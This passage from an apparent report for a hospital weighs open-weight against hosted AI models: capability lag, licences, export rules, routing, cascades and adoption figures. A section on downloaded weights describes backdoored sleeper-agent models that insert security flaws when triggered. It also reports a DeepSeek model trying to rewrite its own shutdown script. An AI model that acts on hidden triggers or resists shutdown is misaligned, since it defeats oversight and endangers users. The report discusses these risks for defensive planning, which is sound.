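| AISI's short cybersecurity tasks | 4 to 5 | July 2026 |
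| AISI's simulated network attacks, best open-weight model | Just under 7 | July 2026 |
| Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 | October 2026 |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 | September 2026 |

The threshold method is simpler than Epoch AI's. It sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and counts the months between the first closed model to pass each threshold and the first open-weight model to do so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed the same ones 4.3 months later. The analysis collected about 110 such gaps.

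### Why the estimates differ

The biggest difference in the table is between public and private benchmarks. Anyone can look up the questions in a public benchmark, so a developer can train on similar ones, on purpose or by accident, which is harder to do with private questions. Epoch AI warns that its estimate of the gap may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. Developers also have reasons to care about public scores, which Interconnects notes directly affect Z.ai's share price.

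Part of the gap on private tests may come from how the models are hosted, though. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through third-party hosts that store nothing, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should.

The gap also depends on the type of task. On AISI's short tasks, which each test one skill, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, an older model, in that test. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks but did worse than a seven-month-old mid-range Claude model on the network attack. Small weaknesses matter more in long tasks because one failed step can block the rest. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because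 it has fewer tests of that kind. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found a gap when it assessed GLM-5.2. It found that the model probably led all open-weight models in cybersecurity at release but was significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models.

Researchers disagree about whether the gap is closing. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that it closes about twice as fast in each new era of language models. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model, but only 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the article treats as the first reliable agent. AISI's estimate of the lag in cybersecurity also fell, from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months. But Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag grew slightly, and in the threshold analysis the gap has widened since January 2025.

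The halving trend is the weakest of these findings. It is based on three eras, and Cloutier and colleagues chose the models and benchmarks for each one partly by taste. It also measures how soon an open-weight model catches up with the first leading model of an era, by which time newer leading models are on sale. They acknowledge that benchmark scores have limits. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on their combined benchmark, but they still prefer Fable for daily work.

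All these estimates leave out unreleased models, so they give a lower bound on the gap between laboratories. Interconnects estimates that Z.ai publishes a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. Cloutier and colleagues put the delay at 218 days for GPT-4 and, assuming a finishing date, 114 days for Fable. If the best open-weight model is four months behind the best released model, and that model was finished almost four months before its release, the gap between the laboratories is closer to eight months. A hospital can't buy an unreleased model, however, so the lag behind released models is the right figure for its decision.

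For general work, six months is a reasonable planning figure, with up to ten for tasks that look unlike public benchmarks. The owner's own schedule then adds to it. If the owner replaces the model every *T* months and the lag at replacement is *L*, the model is on average

*L* + *T* ÷ 2

months behind. With a lag of six months and a yearly replacement, the average is 12 months, rising to 18 just before each change. Replacing the model twice a year brings the average down to nine months but doubles the cost of testing.

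A model that is a year behind can still be good enough. If it already writes summaries that doctors accept, a better hosted model doesn't make those summaries worse. The lag matters most on tasks that only the newest models can do. A model that is behind can also be cheaper. AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2 at list prices, on tasks that both models always solved.

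### The best model for one graphics card

The estimates above concern the best open-weight models, which need one or more servers. A single consumer card can run only much smaller ones. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that fit on such a card matched the leading models from a year or less before. The original text, which Longterm Wiki preserves, gives a lag of 6 to 12 months for an RTX 5090, based on models of up to about 40 billion parameters. Epoch AI cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The RTX 5090 cost under $2,500 at the time, well below half its November 2026 price.

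Small models have continued to improve. 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) reports scores for Qwen4-35B-A3B from the testing company Artificial Analysis, at the model's highest reasoning setting:

| Model | Score on the Intelligence Index |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 |
| Mistral Large 4 (1 trillion parameters) | 26 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 25 |
| Ling-3.2-air (124 billion parameters) | 23 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 |

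No other model with fewer than 150 billion parameters scores as high as the new Qwen model, which comes within a point of one nearly thirty times its nominal size. These scores don't show the current lag in months, because Artificial Analysis revises its index and the scores of earlier leading models may not be comparable. The best hosted models are well ahead of models in this size range. In imec's September tests, models running on one GPU solved at most about half of the programming tasks.

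A model's name can understate how much memory it needs. 智东西 reports that Qwen4-35B-A3B runs in 18 GB, which is consistent with 35 billion parameters at 4 bits. But Qwen's download page for the model lists 57 billion parameters in total, which would take up 28.5 GB at 4 bits. The 35 billion in the name seems to cover only what oaoage calls the main parameters. An RTX 5090 would have plenty of room left for a KV cache if the model takes up 18 GB, but very little if it takes up 28.5 GB, so the owner should test the exact file with a long document before relying on it.

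### Which developers still publish their best models

The lag also depends on developers continuing to publish weights, and some now withhold the weights of their strongest models. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, on 16 November 2026 as a hosted model only. Epoch AI's data list two earlier models, Qwen2.5-Max from January 2025 and Qwen3-Max from September 2025, as also available only through an API, although *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) presents the hosted-only launch as a break with earlier Qwen flagships. Alibaba has sold its largest models this way for nearly two years while giving away smaller ones. Eighteen days after launching Qwen4-Max, it released Qwen4-35B-A3B, which TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes as designed for local deployment.

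Meta changed course more sharply. It published the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025, but a year later it offered Muse Spark only as a hosted model. In a passage on Meta, *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes a judgement that a model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". It also warns that many national AI projects may have to find another base for their models. Meta still offers an open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, under a licence with a revenue limit.

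Moonshot AI, by contrast, began with a closed model. The first Kimi attracted little attention, according to the newsletter Interconnected, so the company published the weights of later ones. It has since tightened its terms. K2's licence, which Willison quotes, only required companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue, or 100 million monthly users, to display the model's name. K3's requires hosts above a threshold of $20 million a year to sign a contract. Interconnected calls that threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company exceeds it.

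Other licences also restrict internal use. According to BestHub, MiniMax M2.7's free terms cover personal projects and non-profit organisations' research and education. They might not cover a non-profit hospital that used the model to treat patients, so its lawyer should check the licence itself.

Safety concerns can delay or prevent a release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Epoch AI later used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks, for about $1,000 each.

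On 3 December, DeepSeek published general rules for releasing model weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describe three tiers. DeepSeek compares each model with its rivals in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

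| Tier | How the model compares | Condition for publishing the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedure |
| L2 | At least as strong as that model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis of dangerous uses, protective measures, tests without safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least as strong as the leading closed models in any area | Documented proof of a safety margin, and the committee's approval |

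DeepSeek approves hosting and publication separately, so it can offer a model through its API without ever releasing it for download. The rules depend on expert judgement rather than fixed limits, so their strictness is hard to predict. They will probably have little effect on small models, most of which belong in the first tier. For the largest models, they could keep the gap from fully closing, because the conditions get stricter as a model approaches the leaders.

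### Chinese developers and government limits

Chinese companies develop many of the strongest open-weight models. CFG, a European think tank, says that DeepSeek and Qwen dominate open-weight model use worldwide, and warns that a country that adopts these Chinese models uncritically replaces one foreign dependency with another. The Chinese and US governments could therefore both affect the supply.

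In a July 2026 speech, Chinese President Xi Jinping called for more open source, but also for security and control. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government has not decided how to balance these goals. Beijing later announced draft export controls, which CNAS, an American think tank, interprets in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* as a sign of a possible shift away from openness.

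Companies in the United States can still use Chinese open-weight models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had not put the models' developers on the Entity List, its main list of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions. It was relying on narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases. A public hospital should check whether any of these measures apply to it.

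K3's licence may have made Moonshot easier to restrict. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former US official, who doubts that courts would let the government ban a simple download, because the law might treat the weights as exempt information. The government has clearer powers to block a contract between an American host and Moonshot, because that is a business transaction. If it did so, customers of American hosts could lose K3, while a hospital with its own copy might be able to keep using it. A government could still forbid certain organisations to use a model they already have.

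### Hidden behaviour in downloaded weights

A developer, or someone who tampers with a model's files, could train a model to behave badly only when a certain trigger appears in the prompt. In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported training models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that the risk is real, but it isn't evidence that any popular open-weight model contains such a trigger.

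Comparing the file's checksum (a short fingerprint calculated from its contents) with the one the developer publishes can reveal tampering after release, but not anything the developer put there. Ordinary testing doesn't help much either, since a model can pass 10,000 prompts if none of them contains the trigger. Testers can learn more by sending pairs of prompts that differ in only one detail, such as the date, the hospital's name or a political topic, and comparing the answers, but they can try only the triggers they think of.

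Limiting what the model can do is more dependable. A summariser with no internet access and no tools can't send records to anyone, whatever its weights contain, but it could still write a false summary. A coding agent is riskier because staff may run the code it writes.

The hospital should also test the model in the setup it will use. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews. Those safeguards run on the provider's servers and don't come with the download, so the 40% figure is the relevant one for local users. Hosted models could contain hidden triggers too, and customers can't examine their weights.

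### Relying on future releases

There are good reasons to expect more free models. Webster notes that observers have predicted a Chinese clampdown since January 2025, yet the releases have continued. Publishing weights brings developers attention they would otherwise have to buy. Moonshot also lacks the computing power to serve everyone who wants its models, so it benefits when other companies host them. Chip makers and cloud companies benefit too, because people need hardware to run the models. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that open weights protect customers from dependence on one supplier, though Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells GPUs to customers who run open-weight models. Because there are developers in China, the United States and Europe, no single government or company can end the supply.

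The reasons to doubt that developers will keep releasing open weights are strongest for the largest models. These are expensive to train, and a developer that gives them away loses sales to other companies that host them. Alibaba already keeps its flagships closed, Moonshot charges hosts, and DeepSeek has reserved the right to withhold a model that becomes too capable. None of these developers has promised customers a next version, and a developer that goes public may face more pressure to earn money from its models.

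Developers are more likely to keep releasing small open-weight models than large ones, because small models cost less to train, raise fewer safety concerns and can be used to advertise the paid models of the same family. A hospital that buys an $8,500 PC to run small models takes a modest risk. Before spending $240,000 on GPUs for large ones, a hospital should make sure that a model it can already download works well enough to justify the price, without counting on later improvements.

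## Dividing work between local and hosted models

An organisation whose local model is weaker than the best hosted ones can still use it for tasks it does well and pay for a hosted model by the token for the rest. It can sort requests by how sensitive their data is. It can also sort them by how hard they appear before any model answers, a method called routing. In a cascade, the local model tries every request first and passes the ones it fails to the hosted model.

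### Sorting by sensitivity

The simplest rule is to choose the model according to where a request comes from. A hospital could send everything from its record system to a local server and let staff use a hosted model for job adverts, leaflets and questions about published research. 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report, describes a similar system at the data-centre company Digital Realty. The company's internal chat program switches between open-weight and commercial models according to the sensitivity of the task, and some company data goes only to models on private infrastructure.

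Routing requests by where their data comes from is safer than having software classify each request as sensitive or not. If that software missed 1% of the hospital's 3,000 patient files a month, 30 files a month would go to the vendor, and the hospital couldn't take them back.

The drawback of sorting requests by sensitivity is that the weaker local model has to handle those that are both sensitive and hard, unless the hospital also has a vendor contract that covers patient data. Sorting this way doesn't reliably save money either, because the local machine has to be large enough for all the sensitive work, regardless of what a vendor would have charged for it.

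### Sorting by difficulty

A router is a small program or model that reads each request and picks the cheapest model likely to answer it well. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, work out what this can save. If the expensive model costs ρ times as much per request as the cheap one, and the router sends it a share φ of the requests, the bill falls by a factor of

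ρ ÷ (φρ + 1 − φ)

The table uses a price ratio of 25, which they consider typical of the gap between a vendor's largest and smallest models.

| Share sent to the expensive model | Bill falls by a factor of |
| --- | --- |
| 2% | 16.9 |
| 5% | 11.4 |
| 30% | 3.0 |
| 89% | 1.1 |

However cheap the small model is, it can't cut costs by more than a factor of 1 ÷ φ, where φ is the share of requests that need the expensive model. A hospital that needs the expensive model for 30% of its requests will pay at least 30% of the original bill.

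The formula assumes that all requests are equally long, but hard ones tend to be longer. In an extreme case, where the 2% of requests that go to the expensive model use 100 times as many tokens as the others, the factor drops from 16.9 to 1.46. If 5% go to the expensive model and use ten times as many tokens, the factor drops from 11.4 to 2.7.

The router also has to distinguish hard requests from easy ones. Suppose the cheap model is right 90% of the time and the expensive one 99%, and the customer wants 98% overall. A router that can't tell requests apart can only split them between the two models at random, so it has to send 89% of them to the expensive one. Knowing the cheap model's average accuracy doesn't help, because the average doesn't identify which requests the model will get wrong.

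Averages can also hide dangerous failures. In another example from Elbakoury and colleagues, the cheap model meets a 99% accuracy target, but all its errors fall on one type of question about drug interactions, which it always gets wrong. A hospital can prevent this with a fixed rule that sends every such question to the stronger model, or with a separate accuracy target for each type of request. Targets such as "95% of the best model's accuracy" are also looser than they sound. If the best model is right 99% of the time, that target allows 94% accuracy, which means nearly six times as many errors.

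### Letting the local model try first

In a cascade, nobody has to predict which requests are hard. The local model answers each one, a check decides whether the answer is good enough, and the hosted model redoes the rest:

expected cost = local cost + share passed on × hosted cost

If a local answer costs $0.01, a hosted one costs $0.08 and the check forwards 30% of requests to the hosted model, the average cost per request is $0.01 + 0.3 × $0.08 = $0.034, compared with $0.08 for sending everything to the hosted model. At these prices, the cascade is cheaper as long as it forwards less than 87.5% of requests. Each forwarded request costs a full run of the large model on top of the local attempt, so *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) describes cascades as a poor fit for strict budgets. In a week of unusually hard requests, the cascade could cost more than using the hosted model alone.

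Checking the local model's answer is the difficult part. One method is to ask the local model the same question several times and send the request to the hosted model if the answers disagree. Five attempts at the full price would raise the local cost to $0.05 and the average to $0.074, which leaves almost no saving. This method also works better for short answers than for summaries, because two good summaries rarely match. Another method is to have the model review its own answer, but it may miss its own mistake.

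The next table shows how an imperfect check could handle 1,000 requests. The numbers are invented, but they match the 30% in the example.

| | Check accepts the answer | Check passes the request on | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local answer right | 650 | 100 | 750 |
| Local answer wrong | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The check catches four-fifths of the mistakes, but 50 wrong answers still reach users. The cascade saves $46 on the 1,000 requests. If the hosted model would have got those 50 right, the cascade saves money overall only if each mistake costs less than 92 cents to fix, which is about 22 seconds of a doctor's time at $150 an hour. Cascades therefore suit work where mistakes cost little or software can find them, such as code that has to pass a set of tests.

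Requests that the check passes on also take longer, because the user waits for both models. With the response times from the speed section, a short reply would take about 6.6 seconds instead of 3.5. A hard question, the kind the local model is most likely to fail, would take about six and a half minutes instead of just over three.

Finally, staff have to maintain two systems and test the cascade again whenever either model changes. A local cost of $0.01 per request is realistic only for a busy machine. The PC with one graphics card costs $1,003 a month with upkeep, so at 3,000 requests a month each local attempt costs 33 cents, four times the hosted price. If 30% of requests are passed on to the hosted model, the PC saves an average of 5.6 cents in hosted fees per request and breaks even at about 17,900 requests a month. A customer can avoid most of the fixed cost by renting the small model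 from a third-party host or by using a vendor's small and large models together.

### How many requests a small model can answer

*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) made the idea well known. Its cascade learned which combinations of hosted models to use for different requests. It matched the accuracy of the best single model, such as GPT-4, at up to 98% lower cost, or beat GPT-4 by 4% at the same cost. The 98% saving is a best case because, by the cascade formula, it requires passing fewer than 2% of equally long requests on to a more expensive model, and few kinds of work are that easy. The later RouteLLM trained its routers on data about which answers people preferred. Savings in the published work that Elbakoury and colleagues reviewed mostly range from 50% to 80%.

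The largest study of local models in this role is *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from Stanford University and the hosting company Together AI gave about a million requests to more than 20 open-weight models with at most 20 billion active parameters.

| Set of requests | Number | What counted as a success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real prompts that people sent to ChatGPT | 500,000 | Another model judged the answer at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B |
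| Reasoning questions, for example in mathematics and physics | 500,000 | Correct answer |
| Graduate-level questions from 285 fields | 26,500 | Correct answer |
| Harder version of a general knowledge exam | 12,000 | Correct answer |

The study's main result is that local models can answer 88.7% of these requests, but a user could reach that figure only by knowing in advance which of the 20 or more models would get each request right. The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, answered 71.3%, up from 23.2% for the best local model of 2023. It is too large for a consumer graphics card, but Qwen3-14B fits on one and answered 60%.

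Some of the gap between 71.3% and 88.7% may be due to luck. The general knowledge exam has ten options per question, so if 20 models guessed independently, at least one would be right 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). The effect is smaller for real models because they know many of the answers and tend to make similar mistakes, but counting a question as correct when any model gets it right always overstates the group's ability.

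Success depended heavily on the type of request. The best local model succeeded on 88.9% of the chat prompts but only 64.9% of the reasoning questions. In technical fields such as architecture and engineering, even the best choice among all the local models reached only about 60%. The main results cover single questions with single answers, so they are weak evidence of how well local models would run agents that work through dozens of steps.

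Saad-Falcon and colleagues also simulated a day in which a router divided 80.2 million requests between four small models on Apple computers and Qwen3-235B on data-centre GPUs.

| Router | Energy saved | Cost saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always right | 80.4% | 73.8% |
| Right 80% of the time | 64.3% | 59.0% |
| Right 60% of the time | 48.4% | 44.5% |

An accuracy of 80% is realistic, since RouteLLM reported 70% to 85%. But the savings in the table are the perfect router's savings multiplied by the accuracy. The simulation assumes that every wrongly routed request falls back to the large model, so a mistake only means a missed saving. A real router usually doesn't detect when it has sent a hard request to a small model, so the user gets a bad answer.

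The saving also comes mainly from using smaller models rather than from running them locally. With the same model and one request at a time, Nvidia's B200 got 1.6 to 2.3 times as much accuracy per unit of energy as the Apple machine, and processing requests in batches widens the gap. A host that ran the same small models in full batches would probably save more energy than the laptops and desktops did.

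### Reading locally and reasoning remotely

A system can split a single job between a local model and a hosted one. In *Minions*, Narayan, Biderman and colleagues (2025) tested this at Stanford with questions about long documents. A small local model read the document, while OpenAI's GPT-4o received only the question and the local model's output.

In the first version, called Minion, the two models simply chatted. This made GPT-4o very cheap to use but lost a good deal of accuracy, because the small model got confused by long texts and by instructions with several parts. The improved version, MinionS, works in a loop:

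1. GPT-4o writes a short program that cuts the document into pieces and attaches one simple instruction to each, such as finding the total revenue for 2015.
2. The local model carries out these small jobs in parallel. It gives an answer with a citation, or abstains if the piece contains nothing relevant.
3. GPT-4o reads the remaining answers, then either replies to the user or starts another round.

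The table shows the share of correct answers on company reports, medical records and research papers. The local model is an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

| System | Company reports | Medical records | Research papers | Average | GPT-4o cost per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o alone | 82.6% | 74.8% | 59.8% | 72.4% | $0.233 |
| Llama alone | 32.6% | 46.8% | 53.8% | 44.4% | None |
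| Minion | 80.4% | 63.5% | 45.0% | 63.0% | $0.008 |
| MinionS | 80.4% | 74.0% | 58.2% | 70.9% | $0.042 |

MinionS, a method for splitting work between a local model and a hosted one, kept 97.9% of GPT-4o's accuracy at 18% of the cost. On research papers, a simple chat between the local Llama model and GPT-4o did worse than Llama alone, so adding a stronger model doesn't help if the two models communicate badly.

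The team counted the local machine as free and estimated the delay rather than measuring it, concluding that answers take at most five times as long in the settings it considered. The savings also depend on very long documents. At GPT-4o's price of $2.50 per million input tokens, a medical question that cost 30 cents involved up to 120,000 tokens, 15 times as many as the hospital's typical patient file. Summarising that file on Sonnet 5.5 costs 2.1 cents, so dividing the work would save little.

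Prompt caching is competitive with MinionS on cost when users ask several questions about one document. On Sonnet 5.5, storing a 120,000-token file once and re-reading it nine times costs about 41 cents before output, or 4 cents per question, compared with 5.4 cents per medical question for MinionS.

A hospital using this method would still need the same safeguards for patient data as for any other hosted use. GPT-4o never reads the whole file, but it receives extracted answers and citations, which could include a name and a diagnosis. Narayan and colleagues left privacy to other techniques.

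### What Vercel's figures show

The most quoted evidence about what companies do comes from Vercel, a software company whose AI Gateway passes developers' requests on to hundreds of models. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, reports that open-weight models processed 56% of the gateway's tokens in August 2026 but accounted for only 14% of estimated spending. The average price ratio follows from these shares:

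(86 ÷ 44) ÷ (14 ÷ 56) = 7.8

The first pair of brackets divides the closed models' share of spending by their share of tokens, and the second does the same for open-weight models. A closed-model token therefore cost about 7.8 times as much as an open-weight token on average. The table repeats the calculation for earlier months. June's figures come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), and July's come from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026).

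| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Implied price ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June | 29% | Under 4% | Over 9.8 |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 6.0 |
| August | 56% | 14% | 7.8 |

In October, heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) put the share of tokens above 70%.

Customers use the two groups of models for different work, so the ratio doesn't mean that a company would cut its bill by 87% if it switched. In July, DeepSeek's cheap models processed nearly a third of the tokens for coding, while Anthropic collected more than 80% of the spending. The ratio also changes with the mix of models, and it fell in July as customers took up Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. Vercel values every request at the list price, so the ratio doesn't reflect negotiated discounts.

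One gateway's figures can't represent all companies, because its customers are developers who can change models by editing one line and often do. Three-quarters of the teams that used it heavily in both June and July changed at least a tenth of their model mix in July. DeepSeek rose from under 1% of the gateway's tokens in April to a quarter in July, while Google fell from nearly 40% to 11%. Token shares also give the heaviest users the most weight, so a few large applications can shift the total while most customers change nothing. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* warns against treating the figures as market share.

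The figures also cover only hosted models, so they don't measure local deployment. In its August edition, Vercel counts as open-weight only the models that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai serve themselves. A hospital that runs GLM-5.3 on its own server doesn't appear in the data. Databricks, which runs a similar gateway for large companies, compares open-weight and proprietary use only for models that it hosts itself.

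Many developers divide their work between models. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, high-volume applications use more than 30 models on average. Customers also divide work between models from a single vendor. Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that two of OpenAI's expensive models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for 71% of spending on the company's models in mid-September but only 27% of the tokens processed.

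### AT&T and more cautious companies

AT&T, the largest named example, runs about 40% of its AI workload on open models and plans to reach 70% within a year, according to 이's summary of the Financial Times report. If the 40% refers to tokens, that is 18 billion of its 45 billion a day, enough to keep many GPUs busy. AT&T also fine-tunes open models on its own data and says they match or beat closed ones on some tasks. The published figures don't separate models run on AT&T's own machines from those run on rented machines, so they don't show how much of the work is local.

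Consultants and analysts saw much less use in the same period. Scott Likens, global chief AI engineer at the consultancy PwC, told Kulp in August that open-weight models were among clients' top three topics, but added, "I don't see it at scale at this point". Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the expense platform Ramp, called the growth in business spending on them "marginal but meaningful".

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Vercel's 56% figure is based on tokens, Ramp measures spending, and Likens was describing PwC's clients. Because open-weight tokens are cheap, a large rise in their use adds little to total spending, and a few heavy users can account for most of that rise.

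That month, the software company SmartBear was testing whether it could route some of its prompts to open-weight models at a lower cost. Smartsheet, which sells work-management software, mostly used models from Anthropic and Amazon. Its chief executive, Rajeev Singh, said it might later route simple tasks to open-weight models.
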